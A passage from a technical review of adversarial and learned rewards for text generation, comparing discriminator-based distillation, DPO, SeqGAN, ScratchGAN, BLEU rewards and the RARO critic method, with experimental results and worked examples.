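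They also measured the discriminator's accuracy, which is how often it scored the teacher's answer above a new answer from the generator. In the run they analysed, accuracy without replay averaged 0.894 but fell below 0.5 six times in 748 updates, with a minimum of 0.414. At those points, the discriminator scored the generator's answers above the teacher's more often than not. With replay, accuracy averaged 0.903 and fell below 0.5 only once, to 0.461.

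The drops suggest that a generator can briefly fool even an updated discriminator. They don't prove that the generator was cycling through old exploits, because the measurements don't show which features of the answers caused the drops. The pool covers only about the last 16 updates, so it can smooth out short-term swings but would no longer contain an exploit that returns after 100 updates.

Keeping older examples can also bias the reward. Suppose the teacher and the current generator both write an answer 30% of the time, but older versions of the generator wrote it 50% of the time. If half the negative examples come from those older versions, the answer's overall rate among the negatives is 40%. The best reward is then $\log(0.3/0.4)$, or −0.29, instead of the 0 it would be with current examples alone, so the update may make the answer less likely even though its frequency is already right.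 Ma and colleagues proved that replaying older examples makes the reward more accurate if it reduces noise by more than it adds in squared bias, but they didn't show that real training meets this condition.

The original adversarial method also looks less effective in their experiments. For Qwen2.5-7B, it beat ordinary distillation by an average of 0.5, 0.1 and 1.9 points under the three judges. Under the second judge, it scored slightly lower than ordinary distillation on two of the four test sets.

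### Accurate discriminators that rank badly

A discriminator can be very good at telling the teacher's answers from the generator's but give all the generator's answers nearly the same score. The reward then gives the generator little information about how to improve, even though the generator has not fooled the discriminator.

Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* that the training loss used by Chi and colleagues favours such flat scores. Suppose the teacher's answer scores 3 and two answers from the generator score 0 and 2. The average loss is 0.18. If both generator answers score 1 instead, their mean is unchanged but the average loss falls to 0.13. The discriminator can therefore lower its loss by removing the difference between the generator's scores, which GRPO needs.

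GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores, so scores of 1.00 and 1.01 lead to practically the same weights as scores of 0 and 2, even if the difference of 0.01 is only noise.

Cui and colleagues measured how often scores were this flat. They called a group of eight answers flat if the standard deviation of its scores was less than 15% of the standard deviation for all answers at that step. About 8.5% of groups were flat at the beginning, middle and end of training. In a test with Llama 3.2-1B, sampling twice as many answers per prompt reduced the share only from 7.98% to 6.83%.

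Their remedy adds a penalty to the discriminator's loss. For each prompt, it sorts the scores $r_{(1)}, \dots, r_{(N)}$ and compares them with evenly spaced percentiles $q_i$ of a normal distribution, centred on the group's mean $\mu$:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(r_{(i)} - \mu - q_i\big)^2$$

For eight answers, the target scores lie 0.16, 0.49, 0.89 and 1.53 above and below the mean. Cui and colleagues gave this penalty a weight of 0.01. They also standardised the scores and raised their absolute values to the power of 1.5 while keeping the signs, which increases the influence of large differences.

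With both changes, fewer than 2% of groups were flat, and each of these contained eight identical answers. The ratings on LMSYS also improved, with Qwen2.5-72B as the judge:

| Generator | Ordinary distillation | Adversarial | With both changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 47.06 | 48.44 | 50.19 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 45.43 | 46.05 | 47.36 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 45.99 | 46.51 | 49.07 |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 43.04 | 42.57 | 44.68 |

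For the smallest Llama model, the original adversarial method did worse than ordinary distillation on LMSYS and SelfInst. A second automatic judge and human evaluators confirmed the modified method's advantage.

The penalty alone was less reliable. For Qwen2.5-3B, it lowered the rating from 48.44 to 47.52 after one adversarial pass through the data but raised it from 48.52 to 49.60 after two. The penalty also forces the scores in every group to spread out, even if all eight answers are equally good, and it doesn't ensure that the best answer gets the highest score.

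A larger discriminator doesn't solve the problem either. When Chi and colleagues paired a 3-billion-parameter generator with a discriminator of 7 billion parameters instead of 3 billion, the LMSYS rating fell from 48.9 to 47.8. For the 7-billion-parameter generator, doubling the discriminator's size lowered the rating from 50.8 to 50.5. Skipping the generator's warm-up lowered it to 49.7, probably because its answers were then too easy to tell from the teacher's.

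### Choosing the negative examples

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SODA*, question whether distillation needs a discriminator. They sampled one answer per prompt from the generator before any training and kept these answers fixed. After a short phase of likelihood training, they used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of a preferred answer relative to a rejected one. The teacher's answers served as preferred and the generator's original answers as rejected.

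This method matched or beat generative adversarial distillation in 15 of 16 comparisons, by about 0.9 points on average. It took about 4 hours instead of 40 for Qwen2.5-7B and used 27% less memory per graphics processor. However, Chen and colleagues copied the adversarial method's ratings from its original paper instead of rerunning it. Small differences in set-up or judging could therefore account for part of the lead in ratings, though they are less likely to explain the difference in computing time.

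They also tested where the rejected answers should come from. The ratings are for LMSYS prompts:

| Rejected answers | Qwen2.5, 3B | Llama 3.2, 3B |
|---|---|---|
| The generator's own, before training | 49.2 | 49.1 |
| Another model's | 48.0 | 48.2 |
| Deliberately poor answers from GPT-4o-mini | 47.7 | 46.9 |
| The generator's own, replaced after 100 steps | 48.5 | 48.1 |
| The generator's own, replaced after 200 steps | 47.8 | 47.4 |

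Negative examples evidently work better when they contain the generator's own mistakes than when they contain errors the generator never makes. A discriminator trained on deliberately poor text would probably have a similar weakness, since it could reach high accuracy without learning to recognise the generator's typical errors.

In the last two rows, fresher negative examples made the results worse. This need not count against updating a discriminator, because DPO makes every rejected answer less likely relative to the teacher's, whereas an adversarial generator learns from differences among its own answers and can still reinforce the best of them. Chen and colleagues explained that a partly trained generator's answers are no longer clearly inferior, so rejecting them gives a weaker and sometimes misleading signal.

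### Is matching human text the right goal?

The label "human" is only a proxy for "good", because human-written text can contain mistakes. In the earlier example, "He go to school yesterday" received a higher reward than the plain correction because human correctors overlooked the error more often than the generator did. At the ideal equilibrium, the generator would overlook it as often as they do.

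Choosing the most probable output would remove an error that nearly all correctors fix, but not one that most of them miss. Likelihood training also teaches a generator to copy errors in the references, and GLEU gives the maximum score for reproducing them. A discriminator is no better protected against these errors, and unlike GLEU, it can penalise a generator simply for making fewer mistakes than people do.

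The same problem affects distillation when the generator becomes nearly as good as its teacher. Chen and colleagues limited their claims to small generators for this reason, warning that models with 72 billion parameters or more may write answers as good as the teacher's. Chi and colleagues' 14-billion-parameter Qwen model already received higher ratings from GPT-4o than GPT-5-Chat did on all four test sets. A perfect discriminator would penalise any difference between the generator's answers and the teacher's, including real improvements.

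Whether a model's text is indistinguishable from another's also depends on which classifier is used. After likelihood training on the larger model's answers, Hasan's small Llama model produced answers that a classifier built on RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, could not distinguish from the larger model's (accuracy 0.499). A classifier built on DistilBERT, a smaller model, reached 0.545. For Qwen, the accuracies were 0.553 with RoBERTa and 0.598 with DistilBERT.

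A generator can be useful even if a discriminator can tell its answers from the teacher's. In the run analysed by Ma and colleagues, the discriminator still recognised the teacher's answer about nine times in ten. Yet the most favourable judge rated the Qwen generators trained with replay at 49.1 to 50.7, close to parity with the reference answers. Some of the differences a discriminator detects may be harmless ones of style, and training to remove them would not make the generator's answers more accurate.

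One alternative is to keep training the two networks against each other, but train the evaluator to predict which text is better. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes one such method, APO, which alternates between training a reward model and a language model without collecting new human judgements at every step. This avoids treating every human sentence as a good example, but the initial judgements used to train the reward model must still be reliable.

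## Which reward works better when many different texts are right?

People preferred stories from generators trained on a learned, adversarial reward to stories from generators trained on BLEU. But for text generated without any input, small adversarial generators did not beat likelihood training once researchers measured variety as well as quality. With large pretrained models, even BLEU can now work as a reward for following instructions.

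### Stories about photographs

In visual storytelling, a generator takes five photographs in order and writes a short story about them. Two people can write very different stories about the same pictures. In one example, two children sit on a porch with backpacks. One writer described a brother and sister looking forward to their first day of school, and another described siblings making up after a quarrel. *BERT-hLSTMs* (2020) notes that this variety makes a good reward hard to find, and that much of the work on the task has gone into looking for one.

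In *No Metrics Are Perfect*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2018) trained a recurrent network with likelihood on about 40,000 stories about photo albums, then continued training with different rewards. Each album had five reference stories. Four of the rewards were the fixed metrics BLEU, ROUGE-L, METEOR (which mainly matches single words) and CIDEr (which measures how close a text is to the majority of the references).

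Their own method, AREL (adversarial reward learning), trains a reward network to score human stories higher than the generator's. The network scores each sentence together with its photograph, so a story gets five rewards instead of one. As in the inverse reinforcement learning method of Shi and colleagues, the generator's update also rewards variety. Wang and colleagues also trained a generator against an ordinary discriminator. The automatic scores were:

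| Reward | BLEU-1 | BLEU-4 | METEOR | ROUGE-L | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (likelihood only) | 62.3 | 13.7 | 34.8 | 29.7 | 8.7 |
| BLEU | 62.1 | 13.9 | 34.6 | 29.0 | 8.9 |
| METEOR | 68.1 | 6.8 | 40.2 | 30.0 | 1.2 |
| ROUGE-L | 58.1 | 0 | 27.0 | 33.8 | 0 |
| CIDEr | 61.9 | 13.8 | 34.9 | 29.7 | 8.1 |
| Ordinary discriminator | 62.8 | 14.0 | 35.0 | 29.5 | 9.0 |
| AREL | 63.8 | 14.1 | 35.0 | 29.5 | 9.4 |

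The generator trained on METEOR had the best METEOR score by far, but it wrote nonsense. One story began "We had a great time to have a lot of the" and later read "The and it were to be the". Its single-word matches (BLEU-1) rose while its four-word matches (BLEU-4) halved, so it had learned which words to use but not how to join them. The generator trained on ROUGE-L kept repeating "we the was a . and to the", which was even worse than the fragmentary summaries Paulus and colleagues got from the same metric.

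BLEU and CIDEr failed in a different way. Training on them changed little, and training on CIDEr lowered the CIDEr score. Many sensible stories scored almost zero on both metrics. One generated story described delicious food and a great time at a restaurant, while the reference praised a nutritious meal with tasty chicken and greens, and the two shared no three-word sequence. If every story sampled for an album scores near zero, the generator has almost nothing to learn from.

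For the human evaluation, Wang and colleagues used 150 sets of photographs and five crowd workers for each. In one test, a worker saw a human story next to a generated one and had to pick the human one. In another, workers compared AREL's stories with those of each other generator. The last two columns give their choices on relevance, meaning how accurately the story described the pictures:

| Training | Mistaken for the human story | AREL more relevant | Other more relevant |
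|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 22.4% | 61.7% | 25.1% |
| BLEU | 23.4% | 55.8% | 27.9% |
| CIDEr | 13.8% | 56.1% | 28.2% |
| Ordinary discriminator | 34.3% | 52.9% | 35.8% |
| AREL | 38.4% | – | – |

Both adversarial rewards beat both fixed metrics by more than ten percentage points in the first test. With 750 judgements for each, AREL's 4.1-point lead over the ordinary discriminator could be chance, but its lead in the direct comparison is too large to be chance. Workers also found AREL's stories more expressive and more concrete than those from every rival method.

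These differences barely showed in the automatic scores. The CIDEr-trained generator scored almost the same as the likelihood-trained one on every metric, yet it fooled far fewer people. Wang and colleagues left the METEOR- and ROUGE-trained generators out of the human tests, but judging by their output, these generators would almost certainly have fooled few people too.

### What SeqGAN claimed

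When a generator writes without any input, a fixed metric has no particular reference to compare its text with. Yu and colleagues claimed that on such text their discriminator-trained generator, SeqGAN, outperformed generators trained by likelihood or with a BLEU reward. Their main evidence came from an artificial task in which a randomly initialised network, called the oracle, supplied the training text in place of human writers.

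An oracle can compute the exact probability of any text. Yu and colleagues drew 100,000 sequences from each generator and averaged their negative log-probabilities under the oracle, so a lower score means more probable text. SeqGAN scored 8.736, the BLEU-trained generator 8.946, the likelihood-trained one 9.038 and random tokens 10.310. Yu and colleagues concluded that a discriminator gives a more general and effective signal than a predefined score such as BLEU.

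The experiments on real text compared SeqGAN only with likelihood training. Seventy experts on Chinese poetry judged whether each of 60 poems was written by a person or a machine. They attributed 60% of the real poems to people, along with 54% of SeqGAN's and 42% of the likelihood-trained generator's. On political speeches by Barack Obama, SeqGAN scored 0.427 on BLEU-4 and likelihood training scored 0.416, with the whole test set as references.

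All these tests score texts one at a time, so they can't detect a generator that keeps writing the same thing. The oracle score even favours such a generator. Suppose people write text A 40% of the time, B 30% and C 30%. A generator that matches these proportions has an average negative log-probability of

$$-(0.4 \ln 0.4 + 0.3 \ln 0.3 + 0.3 \ln 0.3) = 1.09$$

A generator that always writes A scores $-\ln 0.4 = 0.92$, which is better, even though people write something else more than half the time.

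### Measuring quality and diversity together

Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues (2018), in *Language GANs Falling Short*, showed that a likelihood-trained generator can beat SeqGAN on its own test without any further training. They only changed the sampling temperature $\alpha$, which adjusts the probability $p_i$ of each possible next token:

$$p_i(\alpha) = \frac{p_i^{1/\alpha}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/\alpha}}$$

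If three tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, while a temperature of 2 changes them to 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. A generator trained on news produced ungrammatical text at a temperature of 2, readable and varied sentences at 0.7, and the same sentence about a company's share price every time at 0.

The oracle scores below come from the original papers, except for the likelihood-trained generator. RankGAN is the ranking method of Lin and colleagues, and LeakGAN passes information from inside the discriminator to the generator:

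| Generator | Oracle score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| SeqGAN | 8.74 |
| RankGAN | 8.25 |
| LeakGAN | 7.04 |
| Inverse reinforcement learning (Shi and colleagues) | 6.91 |
| Likelihood, temperature 1 | 9.40 |
| Likelihood, temperature 0.4 | 5.50 |
| Likelihood, temperature 0.001 | 4.58 |

A generator gets the best oracle score by writing one sequence over and over, so a good score doesn't show that adversarial training achieved anything that a lower sampling temperature couldn't.

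Caccia and colleagues proposed a temperature sweep. They sample from each generator at many temperatures and plot the quality and diversity of the text as a curve. They consider one generator better than another if it writes better text at the same level of diversity. For real text, one of their diversity measures was Self-BLEU, which compares each generated sentence with the generator's other sentences, so a high value means repetition.

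The table shows why single points can mislead. It gives scores based on runs of up to five words for news sentences and for short image captions. The likelihood-trained generator used a temperature of 0.8 for news:

| Text | News: BLEU | News: Self-BLEU | Captions: BLEU | Captions: Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human training text | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.42 |
| SeqGAN | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.49 |
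| RankGAN | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.62 |
| LeakGAN | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.51 |
| Likelihood | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.38 |

The likelihood-trained generator beats LeakGAN on both news measures. SeqGAN's news sentences match human text less well but repeat each other less, so these two points aren't enough to rank it against likelihood training. The curves show that at every level of diversity in the sweep, the likelihood-trained generator had higher quality than all the generators trained on a discriminator's reward. The result was the same on the artificial task, and on news when quality and diversity were measured with language models instead of BLEU.

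Caccia and colleagues gave adversarial training a generous chance in their comparison. They built an adversarial generator from the best features of several published ones and tried 300 settings for each dataset, six times as many as for likelihood training. The best settings combined long likelihood training with the smallest adversarial learning rate, so the most successful adversarial generators changed least from their starting point. The generator's output entropy also fell sharply as soon as adversarial training began. Much of the apparent gain in quality may therefore have been sharpening, which Choshen and colleagues produced in translation with a constant reward.

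The study had no human ratings, and its measures of quality were imperfect. When Caccia and colleagues set the temperature so that the generator's BLEU matched that of human text, the generated sentences still lacked coherence. They got consistently good sentences only at a temperature where BLEU was twice that of human text.

These results don't overturn the storytelling experiment. Wang and colleagues generated their stories with beam search, which already favours highly probable text, so sharpening is a less likely explanation for AREL's lead. But their workers judged stories individually, and the study didn't measure how varied the stories were.

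### Adversarial training from scratch

If a generator starts from likelihood training and adversarial training barely changes it, we can't tell what adversarial training achieves by itself. In *Training Language GANs from Scratch*, de Masson d'Autume, Rosca and colleagues (2019) therefore trained a generator, ScratchGAN, from random parameters with no likelihood training.

Rewards for whole sentences give a random generator almost nothing to learn from, so ScratchGAN's discriminator scores the text after every token. If $D_t$ is its estimate that the text so far is human, the token's reward is $r_t = 2D_t - 1$, which lies between −1 and 1. Each token is then credited with its own reward and a shrinking share of the later ones:

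$$R_t = \sum_{s=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,s-t}\, r_s$$

Suppose the generator writes "he went school the" and the discriminator's estimates are 0.6, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. The rewards are 0.2, 0.2, −0.6 and −0.8. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the first token's total is 0.05 and the third token's is −1.0, so the update most strongly discourages "school", where the sentence goes wrong. The method also needs no sampled completions, so it takes much less computation than SeqGAN.

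Large batches helped most, because they reduced the noise in the gradient. Regularising the discriminator to keep it from memorising the training text also helped a lot. With these changes, no generator collapsed or diverged in 50 runs with different random seeds.

The main measure was the Fréchet embedding distance. A pretrained network turns sentences into vectors, and the distance compares the average and spread of the vectors for generated and human text. Zero means that the averages and spreads match. On news, ScratchGAN scored 0.015, compared with 0.084 for a SeqGAN-like system that also started from random parameters. ScratchGAN also did slightly better than likelihood training. However, de Masson d'Autume and colleagues had used the distance to choose their best models, which gave ScratchGAN some advantage.

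Likelihood training had a much better (lower) perplexity of 42, against 154 for ScratchGAN and 5,725 for a random generator. Perplexity has the opposite bias, favouring likelihood training because that method directly minimises it. Language-model scores also suggested that likelihood training produced more varied text. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues judged the two methods comparable overall, with ScratchGAN slightly better at global meaning and worse at local consistency. They showed that adversarial training can work without pretraining, but did not show enough benefit to justify the extra difficulty.

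They also found a serious weakness in BLEU and Self-BLEU. A simple model that chooses each word based on the previous four scored 20.67 on BLEU, almost the same as the training text's 20.73. Its Self-BLEU was 19.73, lower than the training text's 20.73. By these measures, its text was about as good as human writing and more varied, but its sentences were very poor. This weakens the part of Caccia and colleagues' evidence that relied on matching words, but not their results with language models or the oracle.

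The review *Neural Language Generation* (2020) considered ScratchGAN and similar attempts and still concluded that adversarial learning hurts performance. It cited unstable training, sensitivity to the random start, and discriminator signals too weak to train a generator to write fluently.

### BLEU as a reward for following instructions

Large pretrained models write fluently before any reward training, so the reward no longer has to teach fluency. In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked whether BLEU could replace a reward model when training these pretrained models to follow instructions.

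They first checked how often BLEU agreed with people who had chosen between two chatbots' answers to the same prompt. They used 889 prompts and had other language models write the references:

| Method of choosing | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| Longer answer | 65.1% |
| BLEU, reference by Qwen2.5-0.5B | 60.9% |
| BLEU, reference by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.5% |
| BLEU, reference by Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o | over 72% |
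| BLEU, five references by strong models | 74.2% |
| Reward model, 8 billion parameters | 76.7% |
| Reward model, 27 billion parameters | 77.6% |

The paper's introduction gives 75.6% for the largest reward model. BLEU came close to the reward models, but choosing the longer answer already worked 65% of the time. A weak model's reference was worse than no reference. Gemini's references were less useful than Claude's, probably because they were 4.5 times as long as the answers being compared, while Claude's were 1.6 times as long. Long references contain many n-grams that neither answer matches, which hides the difference between the two answers.

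For training, Chang and colleagues chose 5,000 prompts from a pool of 50,000, taking those on which the starting model's answers had the lowest BLEU. They sampled eight answers per prompt and updated the generator with GRPO. Other generators trained on the same prompts with likelihood, with the smaller reward model, or with random rewards. GPT-4.1 mini scored the results on four sets of test prompts. The averages were:

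| Training | Qwen2.5, 7B | Qwen2.5, 3B | Llama 3.1, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Likelihood | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| Random reward | 35.3 | 25.8 | – |
| BLEU reward | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| Reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| Developer's own chat version | 51.2 | 39.6 | 40.1 |

BLEU did nearly as well as the reward model on the larger Qwen model and slightly better on Llama, and it was up to 48 times faster to compute. The random reward barely helped one generator and harmed the other, so the training procedure alone doesn't explain the gains. On Llama, likelihood training did best.

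On the creative prompts in one test set, where training on a single reference might be expected to hurt most, the larger Qwen model scored 66.7 after training on BLEU, 67.2 after training on the reward model and 60.4 after likelihood training. In an automatic check of factual claims, the BLEU-trained version did better than the other two on two of three sets of questions and was level with the reward-model version on the third.

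The human evidence is thinner. Two of the paper's co-authors, who had not set up the test, compared 120 pairs of answers without knowing which model wrote them. They rated the BLEU-trained model at least as good as the one trained on the reward model in 67.5% and 52.5% of cases, counting ties in BLEU's favour. The second annotator preferred the other model's answer in the remaining 47.5%, so if more than 5% of the pairs were ties, this person preferred that model more often than the BLEU-trained one.

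There are also signs that training narrowed the range of answers. The BLEU-trained 3-billion-parameter Qwen model began 51.6% of its answers with "Certainly!", although fewer than 1% of the references contained the word. The version trained on the reward model began 70.6% of its answers with "Sure!". Chang and colleagues thought that GRPO had amplified a slight habit from pretraining. That would be another case of sharpening, since BLEU gives almost no credit for the word. They did not measure how much a model's answers to the same prompt varied, so good scores on creative prompts don't show that it kept its variety.

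### Why a crude metric can work here

An instruction often determines much of what a good answer contains, whereas two good stories about a photograph need not share any facts. One user asked for the world population in 2000, in both Ukrainian and English. The reference answer had a heading for each language and the figure 6.1 billion. An answer with the same headings and figure had a BLEU score of 0.18, while one with the wrong figure scored 0.10. BLEU measures word overlap, which here reflected both the correct format and the correct fact.

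A stronger starting model also makes a metric's flaws less dangerous, because the model rarely samples the nonsense that the metric would reward. Chang and colleagues sampled about 40,000 answers. If a pretrained model writes a certain kind of nonsense once in a million answers, that nonsense has only a 4% chance of appearing at all during training. If a weaker model writes it once in a hundred answers, it appears about 400 times. With the stronger model, training mostly uses BLEU to choose among eight readable answers, which is easier than using it to teach a network to write.

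Starting with a capable model isn't enough by itself to prevent it from exploiting the reward, though. The models of Yan and colleagues could already translate before BLEURT training taught them to write about a hotel. BLEU is harder to exploit this way because a text must match the particular reference to score well. Short training probably helped too, since Chang and colleagues went through their 5,000 prompts only once.

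Using several references can make the reward less sparse. Suppose a phrase in a good answer appears in 30% of good references. With one reference, the phrase has a 30% chance of matching, but with five independent references, the chance of at least one match is $1 - 0.7^5$, or 83%. The gain is smaller when similar language models write the references, because those references are less independent. But such models probably phrase their answers more like the generator does, so even a single reference would match more often.

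The training results only partly support this explanation. References from Claude and OpenAI's o4-mini worked best and matched the reward model, and training on five references worked better than training on most single ones. But across the models that wrote references, the correlation between agreement with people and the quality of the trained generator was only 0.34. The main experiments also used just one reference per prompt, and people wrote 45% of the references in the pool.

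The choice of prompts may have mattered as much. When Chang and colleagues trained the larger Qwen model on only 1,000 prompts, it scored 45.3 with the hardest prompts, 40.7 with random ones and 33.4 with the easiest, below its starting score of 34.3. The model already answered easy prompts much like the reference, so the remaining differences in BLEU may have reflected little more than word choice. BLEU was weaker on mathematics in the agreement test, because there are many ways to write the same correct result.

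### A critic learned from demonstrations

A poem has no fixed facts or format for BLEU to match. In *Escaping the Verifier*, Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) instead trained a pretrained model against a critic that learns from experts' answers. Their method, RARO, uses one language model as both generator and critic.

The critic receives a question and two unlabeled answers, one from the expert and one from the generator. After reasoning about them, it picks the better one or declares a tie. The critic earns a reward of 1 if it picks the expert's answer, and the generator earns 1 if the critic picks the generator's. In a tie, each gets a fixed reward between 0 and 1.

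RARO's critic receives the expert's answer and the generator's answer without labels showing which is which, so it can't simply check for an exact copy of the expert's answer, as a discriminator given the reference could. Comparing the two answers still helps when the expert's contains a fact or result that the generator got wrong.

Allowing ties matters once the generator becomes good. If the critic had to choose between two equally good answers, it would guess, and the generator would get 0 or 1 at random. GRPO would treat these as real differences between the generator's samples. If the critic earns, say, 0.6 for declaring a tie, it does best to declare one whenever it is less than 60% sure. Cai and colleagues found that allowing ties was crucial, and that a critic judging single answers made training unstable. They also trained the critic on stored answers from earlier in training so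 that it could still recognize old mistakes.

Cai and colleagues had a specific reason not to rely on likelihood. They wanted the model to reason before answering, but the experts' data contained only answers. The probability of an answer $a$ to a question $q$ is then a sum over every line of reasoning $z$ that could lead to it:

$$p_\theta(a \mid q) = \sum_z p_\theta(a, z \mid q)$$

The sum over all lines of reasoning has far too many terms to compute. The critic scores only the final answer, so the generator can try different lines of reasoning and keep those that lead to high-scoring answers.

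RARO beat the baselines that had no program to check answers, by 13.7% in accuracy on an arithmetic puzzle and 8.2% on general mathematics. On poetry, its win rate against the experts' poems was 19.1% higher than the baselines'. The baselines included likelihood training on the experts' answers, likelihood training on those answers with explanations added by the model, and three rounds of DPO with the expert's answer as the preferred one.

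RARO's arithmetic result is the most convincing. The task is to combine four numbers to make 24, so anyone can check the answers, and RARO came close to the accuracy of training with an automatic checker. But both mathematical tasks have definite right answers. Poetry is the only one of the three tasks where many different texts are right, and GPT-5 judged the poems. The critic and the judge are both language models and may favour the same style, so a higher win rate from GPT-5 is weaker evidence of what readers prefer than the choices of Wang and colleagues' crowd workers.
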